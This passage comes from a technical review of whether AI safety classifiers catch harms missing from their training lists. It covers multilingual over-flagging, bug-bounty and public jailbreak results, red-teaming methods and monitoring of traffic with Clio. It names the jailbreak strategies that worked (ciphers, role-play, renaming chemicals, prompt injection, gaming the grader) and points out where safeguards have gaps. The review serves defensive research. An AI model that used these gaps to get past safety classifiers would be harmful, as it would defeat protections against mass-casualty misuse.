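| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The figures in this breakdown very probably come from PolyGuardPrompts, although *HaloGuard 1.0* describes it as an internal evaluation. Weighting each group by its number of languages in that benchmark reproduces the reported averages for F1 and false positives. If the figures do come from PolyGuardPrompts, the "Indic" group contains only Hindi and the "Southeast Asian" group contains only Thai.

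The classifier flags most prompts in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, whether or not they are harmful. It catches 94.2% of harmful Indic prompts but also flags more than two-thirds of the harmless ones. A larger version, with 4 billion parameters, wrongly flags somewhat fewer harmless prompts (60.7% for Indic and 52.6% for Southeast Asian) but misses more harmful ones (9.3% and 12.0%). Its F1 score is less than two points higher in each group, so it is hardly better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

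Astroware's own composition figures contradict its explanation that these two groups have the smallest share of harmful data. The Chinese, Japanese and Korean group, the European and Semitic group and the Arabic-script group all have smaller shares and much better results. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference either, since every group averages roughly 4,300 to 5,400 harmful records per language, and the European and Semitic group, which did best, has the fewest. The choice of translator doesn't explain it, because the same model translated both the Indic languages and the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group. Astroware also says it held back more data from training in the two weak groups and lost more of their harmful records to refusals. Those remain possible causes, as do poor translations and the base model's knowledge of Hindi and Thai.

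An earlier mistake at Astroware is better evidence that lopsided data can lead to over-blocking. At one point the company had translated only its harmful examples. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. When the training data had no translations, the classifier's main failure was letting harmful prompts through. Whether the classifier blocks or passes unfamiliar text depends on what else is in the data and where the threshold is set. A developer facing a 68.5% false-positive rate would want to raise the threshold, which would reduce over-blocking but let more harmful prompts through.

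The data covers combinations even more thinly. Every translated record uses a single language, so the data only partly covers prompts that mix Hindi and English, for example. Astroware translates the plain prompts but not the versions with role-play or false claims of authority. The classifier therefore has to generalise to role-plays in Hindi from role-plays in English and plain requests in Hindi.

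### Serious harms with a harmless label

A less obvious cause is that some harmful subjects are labelled harmless. The harmless constitution that Sharma and colleagues used for their chemical-weapons classifiers covers harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects that the classifiers are meant to let through. This last group includes planning a school shooting, carrying out a ransomware attack and sabotaging critical infrastructure.

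If the data left these subjects out, the classifier's scores for them would depend on how closely they resemble its training examples, and could be high. Labelling them harmless instead trains the classifier to score them low, and probably lowers its scores for similar subjects too. A new kind of harm that has more in common with sabotaging infrastructure than with making chemicals would tend to get a low score, even though nobody decided that the classifier should pass it.

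Several entries seem designed to teach the classifier to distinguish a harm from the words that describe it. The harmful list covers evading controls on chemicals, scaling up production, and developing targeting or release systems. The harmless list covers evading controls on plants, scaling up agriculture, targeting systems for assassination, and release systems for a computer program. A classifier that reacted to "targeting system" in any setting would wrongly flag the assassination example. Training therefore discourages the loose associations that might have caught an unlisted weapon.

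Sharma and colleagues have good evidence that the harmless constitution helps with the task they set. They retrained the classifiers without the synthetic data generated from it, keeping only the fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. They report that including the synthetic data improves robustness by over 40%, but don't specify whether this is a relative change or percentage points.

Harmless examples make a classifier better at stopping attacks, probably because the developer has to cap false positives. For example, without the harmless constitution, a few ordinary chemistry questions might score as high as 0.9. The developer would have to set the threshold above 0.9 to let them through, which would also let through an attack that scores 0.7. If training on harmless examples brought those questions down to 0.5, the developer could lower the threshold to 0.6, and the classifier would stop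 the attack.

The researchers also removed one group of subjects at a time. Every removal made performance worse, especially for the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. So teaching the classifiers to allow requests about school shootings and ransomware made them better at recognising requests about chemical weapons. The experiment measured performance on the chemical-weapons task, so it can't show how much worse the classifiers became at detecting other harms.

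In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues also reduced false positives by adding subjects that a previous version of the classifier had wrongly refused to the harmless list, then retraining. Each round makes the classifier less likely to flag things outside its assigned harm. This is useful when the flagged subject is soap-making, but riskier when the classifier happened to flag something dangerous that wasn't on the harmful list.

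### The starting model and the harms with no owner

The choice of starting model has a similar effect. A model already trained to be harmless learns the written list less well than a base model, though it might catch an unlisted harm because it treats a wider range of content as harmful. Sharma and colleagues kept the data and training settings fixed and also tried a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with additional training to be only helpful, which also did worse than the base model. Earlier training of either kind seems to make it harder for a model to learn a precise new rule.

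The designers did all of this for precision. A classifier that accurately separates chemical weapons from other subjects can be strict about those weapons without disrupting other conversations. Sharma and colleagues also describe their classifiers as one layer among several, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are in different places. On that view, another layer can deal with the subjects this one doesn't cover.

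If nobody has assigned a harm to a safeguard, the only protection against it is general, mainly the guarded model's training to refuse. In Sharma and colleagues' main automated test, that training alone blocked 14% of disguised chemical-weapons requests, and adding the classifiers raised this to over 95%. The test consisted of deliberate attacks that had already worked on a helpful-only model, so the guarded model would presumably refuse a much larger share of plain requests. But it might not recognise a plain request as dangerous if its trainers hadn't thought of the harm either.

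Adding more classifiers, each with a narrow subject, doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a developer has one for chemical weapons, one for biological weapons and one for cyberattacks, and each is trained to let through content about the other two subjects. A harm that none of them covers may then get through all three, because each has been trained to allow harms outside its own subject.

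## Do these classifiers catch harms they were never trained on?

Classifiers can often recognise inputs that differ from their training examples, which is called generalisation. A classifier may generalise to new forms of a harm listed in the constitution, or to harms that its training data never represented. It may be good at one and poor at the other, but the two are easy to confuse because a paper can describe either as performance on "unseen" inputs.

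### New disguises for a listed harm

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on questions in new forms. They disguised ten questions about chemical weapons with combinations of jailbreak techniques drawn from published work, the company's own red-teaming, and text transformations such as ciphers and translation. They also built a held-out set of 5,681 attempts with techniques and transformations that the training pipeline had not used, including some entirely new jailbreaks and some attacks aimed specifically at classifiers.

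Adding the classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts blocked from 14% to over 95%. No single transformation produced answers to all ten questions. The bar for a successful jailbreak was low, since an answer could count if it covered a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only model's answer and at least two distinct harmful topics.

All ten questions lay inside the constitution, so the test included no harm that the constitution omits.

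The set was also less unfamiliar to the output classifier than to the input classifier. The held-out techniques changed the prompts, which only the input classifier checks. A strange prompt can still produce a harmful answer similar to those in the output classifier's training data. The output classifier did better on the held-out attempts than on the others. Sharma and colleagues therefore caution that the set wasn't explicitly outside that classifier's training distribution. They also suspect that the held-out jailbreaks made the guarded model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

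The researchers tuned the thresholds on their jailbreak collection and don't say whether they left out the held-out attempts. Including them would probably have inflated the result only slightly, because there were just two thresholds to adjust.

Part of the success may come from flagging text because it is strange. Besides the rule against teaching the model a cipher, the input classifier's instructions include one to flag any conversation too obscure to understand.

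Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers from models of five sizes, each on the same amount of data. Larger classifiers caught more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate, and larger input classifiers lost less performance between familiar and held-out attacks. More training data and more kinds of transformation also helped, although the transformation experiment used only a quarter of the data. These results are encouraging for catching new forms of attack, but they don't establish whether a larger classifier is also better at catching an unlisted harm.

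Even generalisation to new forms can fail. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained a language model itself not to comply with successful attacks, and the improvement didn't reliably carry over from text to code. Astroware's early trouble with translated requests is another example.

### Unfamiliar formats

The input changes form more when a classifier trained on chat messages has to judge an AI agent's log, which includes tool calls and their results. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compared several classifiers on such logs and on two tests that require applying a policy supplied with the input. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unsafe cases.

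| Classifier | Trained mainly for | Agent logs (ATBench) | Supplied policies (PolicyGuardBench) | Supplied policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Prompts and responses | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Prompts and responses | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG, 4B | Agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard, 4B | Policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard, 0.6B | Five formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

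Qwen3Guard scored between 74.7 and 85.2 on four ordinary prompt benchmarks but only 9.8 on agent logs. Unless nearly all its flags were wrong, a score that low means it missed almost every unsafe log. Content may explain some of the drop, because agent logs can contain risks that arise only when a model acts. Still, these results make it hard to assume that a classifier that catches harmful chat requests disguised in new ways will also work on a new kind of input.

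UniGuard is Pham and colleagues' own attempt to fix this. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented each in up to five formats: a prompt, a response, a conversation, a single agent's log and a log of several agents. They then trained Qwen3Guard to give versions of the same case similar internal representations. If z(i) is the representation of one version, z(p) is that of another version of the same case, and t is a constant, this part of the training minimises:

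loss = −log [exp(z(i)·z(p)/t) / Σ exp(z(i)·z(a)/t)], averaged over the other versions p

The sum in the denominator runs over the examples a that the method compares with version i, including those from other cases. The loss falls as versions of one case move closer together and other cases move further away. Without this loss term, UniGuard's score on agent logs fell from 66.4 to 42.6.

UniGuard's training data included agent logs, so ATBench tested it on a new log format. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench tested it on new policies. Pham and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it can handle entirely new areas of harm. Their method trains the classifier on variations of known harms, so it can't produce examples of a harm that isn't already on the list.

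Classifiers can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar input. Qwen3Guard's confidence on agent logs differed from its accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points, compared with 8 for UniGuard. Developers who want to send unfamiliar cases to human reviewers therefore can't rely on low confidence to identify them.

### Removing topics from training

The most direct way to test a classifier on new content is to remove a topic from its training data and see whether it still catches that topic. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) did this in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, using WildGuardMix, a dataset that sorts unsafe prompts into topics. Their classifier is a small language model that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and highlights the words behind its decision. They chose four topics at random, removed all four at once, and compared the retrained classifier with one trained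 on the full dataset.

| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 with the topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Three topics barely changed. The fall for copyright was probably worse than it looks. WildGuardMix assigns topics to unsafe prompts, so each topic's test set may contain no safe ones. In that case no flag can be wrong, and if R is the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier catches:

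F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

At an F1 of 87.3, the classifier would then miss about 23% of the copyright prompts, and at 62.2 it would miss about 55%.

The other results are somewhat weaker than they look. A second misinformation topic, on causing material harm by spreading misinformation, stayed in the training data, so the removed one was hardly new to the classifier. No remaining topic was as close to violence, though they did include hate speech and encouragement of unsafe actions. The score for violence rose slightly after the topic was removed, which suggests that differences of about a point are noise. Islam and Surdeanu give no margins of error for this test.

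Islam and Surdeanu's set-up also differs from that of a constitution-trained classifier for catastrophic harms. WildGuardMix covers mostly everyday harms, and none of the topics they list results for is specifically about chemical or biological weapons. They also left the removed topics out of training entirely, whereas Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers learned to classify some serious harms as harmless.

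Islam and Surdeanu conclude that their classifier learns general signs of unsafe behaviour instead of memorising each topic's vocabulary. This has some support, since the version trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged only 5.6% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. But individual words still matter. Hiding the three words that this version rated most unsafe lowered its F1 on WildGuardMix from 87.1 to 77.0. For a version trained and tested on another dataset, AEGIS2.0, hiding three words lowered F1 from 86.5 to 40.4. A request for copyrighted text may contain no alarming words, which could explain why performance dropped most on that topic.

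Training on one dataset and testing on another gives a less clear-cut test. A larger version of the classifier scored 79.0 on WildGuardMix after training on AEGIS2.0, compared with 87.7 after training on WildGuardMix itself. For three-quarters of the test prompts, even the closest training prompt shared less than a fifth of its vocabulary with the test prompt. But both datasets cover many of the same general harms, so it is unclear how much the result reflects new wording and how much it reflects some new content.

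### Harms outside a classifier's list

Another approach is to test an existing classifier on harms its developers didn't include. In *HoloAegis*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran ShieldGemma, a classifier with 2 billion parameters, on 320 examples from HarmBench. ShieldGemma's published list of harms covers hate, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a harmful example higher than a harmless one, was 0.34, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. WildGuard, a larger classifier, had an AUC of 0.79. Li and colleagues attribute ShieldGemma's poor performance to HarmBench's less direct harms, such as phishing, copyright infringement and psychological manipulation.

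This result is consistent with classifiers being weak on harms outside their lists, but it is weak evidence. A result below 0.5 means that ShieldGemma rated the harmless examples as more suspicious than the harmful ones, so the result depends heavily on which harmless examples were in the test. The prompt also asks ShieldGemma to apply its stated policies, and passing a copyright request may be correct under them. Li and colleagues issued this version of their paper partly to replace earlier figures that they couldn't trace to experimental records.

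Some newer classifiers don't rely on a fixed list of harms. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one that takes a piece of content and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence. Its developers generated part of the training data from 73 narrow categories and tested the classifier on examples from 52 separate ones, written by different language models. It scored an F1 of 91.3 on this test, although the new categories covered areas of harm similar to those in the training set.

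This type of classifier can apply a new rule as soon as someone writes it, without retraining. But the developers gave it a hand-written question for every test category, so the test measured how well it finds harms that someone has already named. Nobody can write a specific question for a harm they haven't thought of, and with a general question, such as whether the content is harmful, the classifier would again have to recognise the harm unaided.

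### Why familiar wrongs may carry over better

If these classifiers catch harms they were never trained on, it is probably because language models learn a general notion of harm during pretraining, when they learn to predict huge amounts of ordinary text, including news, law, fiction and arguments about right and wrong. Training on data generated from a constitution then adjusts a model that already associates certain subjects and purposes with wrongdoing.

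Li and colleagues' own method gives some evidence for this. They took a general-purpose language encoder, which turns text into numerical representations, and without any safety training used it to score each new prompt by how close it was to clusters of labelled safe and unsafe examples. The method reached an AUC of 0.96 on toxic prompts, about the same as WildGuard, so the encoder must already have represented toxic and ordinary prompts differently. It reached only 0.62 on XSTest, the benchmark of harmless questions with alarming words and their harmful counterparts, so the representations seem to capture subject and wording better than purpose. Because the method used labelled examples from each benchmark, the results show that familiar harms are easy to separate once someone has labelled them, but they don't show that the method would find an unlisted harm.

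*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that safety classifiers partly treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Requests about violence or fraud often contain such wording, so a classifier may catch them even if it never trained on those topics. A harmful request for technical help might mention only quantities, temperatures and equipment, not its purpose. Among harms a classifier never trained on, technical ones could therefore be harder to catch than violence or fraud, although neither Karne nor Islam and Surdeanu tested that comparison.

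Technical harms also require more knowledge to detect. Almost any language model can classify stabbing someone as harmful, but recognizing that an ordinary-looking laboratory procedure leads to something dangerous may take specialist knowledge. A larger classifier is more likely to have that knowledge, so size might help with new content as well as new forms. However, Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of size only on questions about listed harms.

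Training on harmless examples may make these classifiers more likely to miss harms they weren't trained on. Anthropic's harmless constitution includes industrial processes, metallurgy, spectroscopy and nanomaterials, and an unlisted technical harm could resemble those topics more than anything on the harmful list.

On the other hand, few dangerous projects are purely technical. A person planning an attack may also ask about avoiding suppliers' checks or choosing a target, and a classifier could detect the wrongdoing in those requests even if it didn't recognise the weapon. This protection is weaker if the person asks the guarded model only for technical help and works on the rest of the plan elsewhere. A harm close to a listed one may also involve the same steps, so a classifier trained on the production and release of Schedule 1 chemicals might well flag those steps for a chemical that isn't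 on the schedule.

### An experiment that would settle more

A stronger test would remove one catastrophic category from a constitution, regenerate the training data, retrain the classifier, and test it on the removed category. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar experiment when they retrained their classifiers without certain groups of harmless subjects, but they kept the full list of harmful ones.

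The developer would have to remove the category from the training data as well as the list. If a CBRN constitution no longer mentioned biological weapons, the generating model might still write about them under a neighbouring heading, and automated red-teaming might reuse old questions about them, so someone would need to search the new data for this material. The classifier's instructions could also affect the result. Anthropic's input classifier is given a task description that refers broadly to causing "widespread harm via chemical weapons" and includes an instruction to ignore other forms of harm. The broad description could help the classifier catch a chemical harm deleted from the constitution, but the instruction to ignore other harms could make it let a biological one through.

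The full and reduced datasets should be the same size, because more data improves performance by itself. Each classifier's threshold should give the same false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. Training one version without the category and another with it labelled harmless would help measure how much detection is lost when narrow classifiers learn to pass each other's subjects.

Specialists who hadn't seen the constitution could then write the test requests, which should range from openly malicious to purely technical. Some should be plainly worded, because if every request were disguised, a miss could be due to the disguise rather than the unfamiliar harm. The test also needs harmless questions on the same subject. Otherwise a classifier that flags every question about biology would appear to have recognised biological weapons.

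One way to score the result is to let h be the share of harmful requests in the deleted category that a classifier flags, and b the share of harmless questions on the same subject that it flags:

carry-over = (h(deleted) − b(deleted)) / (h(full) − b(full))

A carry-over of 1 means that the classifier distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well without training on the category, and 0 means that it can't distinguish them at all. Suppose the full classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, while the reduced classifier flags 60% and 45%. The reduced classifier still catches more than half of the harmful requests, but its carry-over is only 15/90, or about 17%. Most of its apparent success comes from flagging requests on the subject whether or not they are harmful. This offers some protection, but the developer would probably train it away after users complained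 about wrongful refusals.

Repeating the test with deletions of different sizes, from one part of the delivery section to an entire type of weapon, would show how far carry-over extends. The developer could also test whether a classifier built from a model already trained to be harmless does better on the deleted category than one built from a base model. Testing a model that has no classifier training, only a general instruction to flag catastrophic harm, could show how much of the detection comes from the model's existing knowledge.

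An outside group could try a version of this experiment without running the generation process again, by deleting one area of harm and its paired harmless examples from Astroware's released dataset. The result would apply to a classifier that reads only prompts and has a catch-all category for general harm, so it might not carry over to Anthropic's system.

Even the full experiment would probably overestimate how well a classifier catches harms that nobody has foreseen. A developer can delete only a category that somebody has already described, and the base model's pretraining text almost certainly covered biological weapons. Good performance would suggest that a classifier can catch a known danger that its developers forgot to include. For a danger that nobody has written about, the model would lack that background knowledge as well as the training examples. A harder version of the experiment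 would also remove the subject from the pretraining text, or use an older base model and a danger that became public after its training ended.

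## How are the uncovered regions found?

Deleting a category from a constitution tests how a classifier handles a harm that somebody has already described. A search can find harms missing from the constitution's list only if something other than the constitution chooses the subjects and the judge of the results can recognise a harm without relying on the list. Most of the effort that developers have reported went into searches that take their subjects from the list.

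| Search method | What chooses the subjects | What decides that an answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty and public demonstration | The developer's set questions | Comparison with an unguarded model's answer |
| Automated red-teaming | Queries generated from the constitution | Models applying set definitions of harm |
| Astroware's weekly contest | The developer's list of targets | A rubric, or a match with a planted secret |
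| Diversity-seeking search | Usually a fixed list of risk categories | Usually an automated score |
| Open-ended expert exploration | The experts | The experts |
| Traffic analysis | Users | A language model, then human reviewers |

### Anthropic's bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Sharma and colleagues described one in 2025 that they organised with HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. They received 800 applications, used a Claude model to score the written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people, most of whom had tried jailbreaking before. The researchers estimate that 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

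Participants had a description of the system's design and two months to get detailed answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons. One report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. A language model graded each answer against a rubric of key points from a helpful-only model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the helpful-only answers. Participants learned which of their answers had passed, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once.

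To estimate the total effort, the researchers divided the usage logs into periods of equal length and counted a participant as working in any period with at least one query. They chose the period length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. The true figure may be lower, because people can overstate their hours.

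The programme produced 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six. At the full detail of an unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. The analysis left out 28 reports, of which 17 were not applicable, nine attacked the wrong domain and two had later replacements.

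The researchers traced one report that at first looked like a complete success to a deployment mistake, which let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had recognised the harm, so changing the constitution or the training data would not have helped, and only a test of the whole system could have found the mistake.

Many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it looked innocent, and others got very long answers that earned rubric points by their length. The researchers later ran a random tenth of the programme's prompts through several versions of the system. Even a helpful-only model with no classifiers gave passing answers to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed what the questions meant to get past the safeguards. Training the model to refuse brought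 this down to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

Disguising a question about a listed harm enough to pass the classifier may distort it so much that it no longer gets a useful answer. A plain request about an unlisted harm would avoid this problem.

Success also varied greatly between questions. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question at half detail, while more than 30 did for the easiest. The subject must have made some difference, since participants could try the same disguises on every question. The training data may have covered some subjects more thinly than others, though some questions may have been easier to reword or to grade leniently. A developer could investigate by counting the training examples that resemble the easiest question. Set questions may therefore help find unsampled harms, but only on the few subjects the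 developer has chosen to ask about.

### The February 2025 demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a similar format, but the result was different.

| | Bug bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | About 3,700 |
| Set questions | Ten, on CBRN weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
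| People who passed every question | None | Four |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |
| Total payments | $95,000 | $55,000 |

According to Anthropic's account of the demonstration, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, and four participants did in the last two. One of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another came close to having one, but had to give the model parts of the answer to pass the last question. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, the same as its total number of participants, so the total may leave out people who never passed it.

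Two features of the demonstration made attacks easier than they would be in normal use. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, but in a live service it could watch for users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses they found. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that fixing this would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions.

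The most successful strategies all changed the form of a request but kept its subject. They were ciphers, role-play, replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words, and prompt injection, in which text given to the model contains instructions meant to override the ones it already has.

Neither programme could have found a missing category. A participant who noticed that Claude would freely explain an unlisted way to kill large numbers of people could not have used this to answer a question or claim a prize. In the bug bounty, the researchers set aside nine reports for attacking the wrong domain. This was reasonable, since the classifiers had not been instructed to block harms outside CBRN, and the nine may well have been ordinary jailbreaks on other subjects. But the same rule would have excluded a report of a serious non-CBRN harm that the constitution had omitted.

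Set questions let a developer compare attacks, pay people consistently and say exactly what nobody managed to do. They are also safer than asking hundreds of strangers to invent new methods of mass harm and check whether a model will help. Sharma and colleagues chose questions that didn't reveal dangerous information. They advise other developers to pick questions that a real attacker would need answered, and acknowledge that preset questions leave the classifiers' robustness in other settings unknown. Anthropic used set questions again when it tested its 2026 system.

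### Automated red-teaming

Automated red-teaming can try far more ways of disguising a forbidden query than people can. But Anthropic's version takes its forbidden queries from the synthetic data generated from the constitution, so it has the same limit as the set questions.

Some of the pipeline's attacks drift off topic, and one of these could happen to elicit an unlisted harm. The pipeline would probably discard it, because the models that judge success use specific definitions of harmful information, and a later filter also removes answers that stray from the original query.

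Most of the discarded answers are probably useless. But they are the only part of the output that was not selected using the constitution, so a developer looking for missing categories could have a specialist read a sample before deleting the rest.

### Astroware's weekly contest

An appendix to *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a weekly contest that tests each new version of a classifier. For four days, participants can submit attacks on an AI agent that has access to tools, and the classifier screens each prompt before the agent receives it. A language model scores the agent's response as a refusal, a partial success or a full success. Astroware spends the other three days retraining the classifier on the attacks that worked.

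The contest's targets are harmful content, such as help with violent crime or building weapons, and secrets that Astroware has planted in the agent's environment, including database credentials and the keys that let software use an online service. The judge assesses content against a rubric of the expected unsafe behaviour. It checks secrets for an exact match with the planted text, so it rejects even convincing fakes.

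As described, this process can't add a category, because each round produces only more attacks to train on. If an entrant got the agent to help with a harm that no rubric covered, there would be no rubric for scoring the entry. The contest pays more for novel attacks and removes entries that are too similar, but both rules encourage new ways of reaching the existing targets. Astroware's staff could read the entries, notice an omission and write a new subcategory for a later release, but the appendix doesn't include this step.

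The planted secrets are a partial exception. None of the constitution's 29 areas of harm specifically covers an agent leaking its own credentials, although privacy violations and offensive cyber come close. Retraining on successful thefts could therefore teach the classifier about a harm that the constitution barely mentions. But someone at Astroware had to think of that harm before planting the secrets, so this method still depends on the developer's foresight.

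The contest also can't find weaknesses in Hindi or Thai, where HaloGuard's results are poorest, because entries must be in English, though participants can encode them. Astroware hasn't yet published figures showing how much the classifier improves from one round to the next, and lists this as future work.

### Searches that reward diversity

An automated attacker that only tries to maximise harm may settle on one effective kind of attack and repeat it. Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. In a well-known version, MAP-Elites, the designer makes a grid in which each cell stands for a combination of traits, and the program keeps the best solution for each cell. A grid for attacks might have harm categories along one side and styles along the other, with one cell for fraud through role-play and another for fraud in slang.

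Samvelyan and colleagues brought this approach to language models in 2024 with Rainbow Teaming, which *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an open-ended search for adversarial prompts. A successor, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), trains attacking models to produce attacks that combine a chosen risk category and attack style. It takes its styles from an expanded version of Rainbow Teaming's list and its risk categories from the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

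With ten categories and ten styles, such a grid has 100 cells, all within those ten categories. It ensures that every listed category is tested, and it can show that a classifier handles role-play well for violence but badly for fraud. This helps find unsampled and unlearned harms. But if the categories come from a safety classifier, the search will miss the categories that classifier omits. Using a different developer's list would help a little, since it might include something the constitution leaves out.

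*Incremental Speciation* groups prompts into "species" by how compatible their text is, instead of using a grid. The connections between prompts determine which ones can combine to produce new ones. In principle, this could lead to a subject that no designer listed. However, two prompts can be worded very differently and still be requests for the same thing, so much of the variety may again be in form.

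A developer could aim this kind of search more directly at coverage gaps by adapting novelty search, an older technique that rewards a solution for being far from those already found. Rewarding distance from the classifier's training data instead would push the search towards subjects that the data doesn't represent. Most of those subjects would be harmless, so the search would also need a way to pick out the dangerous ones. A safety classifier with a fixed list of harms could miss an unlisted harm even when the search had found it. A general-purpose language model might do better, if it could recognise the danger.

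### Open-ended exploration by experts

Specialists can recognise dangers that a general-purpose model would miss, and they don't need a list to work from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes red-teaming by domain experts from open-ended work that looks for new risk factors. A toxicologist who is free to choose what to test might quickly think of a danger the constitution omits, and could then judge whether the model's answer would help someone cause harm. This is the most direct way to find a gap before anyone tries to exploit it.

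Developers don't always ask for open-ended red-teaming, which looks for risks they haven't already specified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives NVIDIA a score of 10% for how its safety framework uses red-teaming findings, because the framework covers only risks the company had already specified. The paper recommends open-ended red-teaming, and says developers who find a new risk should also reassess other areas it might affect. This advice also applies to a constitution. If experts find that the chemical section overlooks a way to release a chemical, the biological section may have the same omission.

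Asking red teamers for something new isn't enough to find missing harm categories either, because a new strategy may still target a familiar harm. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red-teaming practice, found that defenders who know the harm categories in advance often strengthen their systems against them, so testing those categories has less impact. Organisations then press red teamers for something new. One participant's team was told to invent new strategies and avoid its old ones, which can leave known weaknesses only partly tested. To find missing categories, a developer would have to ask specifically for new harms.

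Experts can miss gaps too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, and that the results depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. Specialists in a field have often read the same literature as the people who wrote the constitution, so they may overlook the same things. Three of Sharma's co-authors advised on areas of harm for the Anthropic system. Someone from outside the company, or from a neighbouring discipline, would be less likely to share their assumptions.

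The work is also hard to scale because few people have the right knowledge. A written account of an overlooked danger would be useful to an attacker, so a developer has good reason to keep the findings secret. That secrecy makes it difficult for anyone else to check how thorough the search was.

### Reading real traffic with Clio

Users ask about things that neither developers nor experts would think to test. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in user conversations without deciding in advance what to look for. A language model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating what the user wanted. The system turns the summaries into numerical representations of their meaning and groups those that are close together. A model then gives each group a title and description, and the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts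 can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost about $49, so a developer could afford to repeat the search often.

To look for mistakes by Anthropic's existing classifiers, the researchers had a Claude model rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They compared the average rating in each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers were probably missing concerning conversations in groups with high ratings but few flags.

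The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They enforced Anthropic's general usage policy, and the study came out before the company published its constitution-trained system. When the classifiers missed a conversation, the model they guarded could still refuse the user's request.

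Clio also found a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic removed. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable by itself, and the abuse was visible only when the requests were viewed together. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can't catch this, even if its list of harms is complete.

Anthropic used Clio in the same exploratory way after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and again before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its usage policy already banned. The policy also covered every specific abuse that Tamkin and colleagues describe, partly because it is broad. The chemical-weapons constitution covers much less, so the same search might well find harms that it omits. In the published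 cases, though, Clio found gaps in enforcement but no entirely new type of harm.

Rare harms are the hardest for Clio to find. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. Suppose a group of 1,000 conversations includes two requests for help with an unlisted weapon. If both are rated 5 and all the others 1, the group's average is 1.008, so the two requests don't stand out. The researchers' chart of these comparisons leaves out groups that average below 1.75. This group would appear only if almost a fifth of its conversations were rated 5. Sorting groups by their highest rating could reveal such cases, but with many more false alarms.

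The ratings also come from a language model, which may miss the same dangers as the classifier. A technical question about a danger that Claude doesn't detect would get a rating of 1 and be grouped with ordinary chemistry questions.

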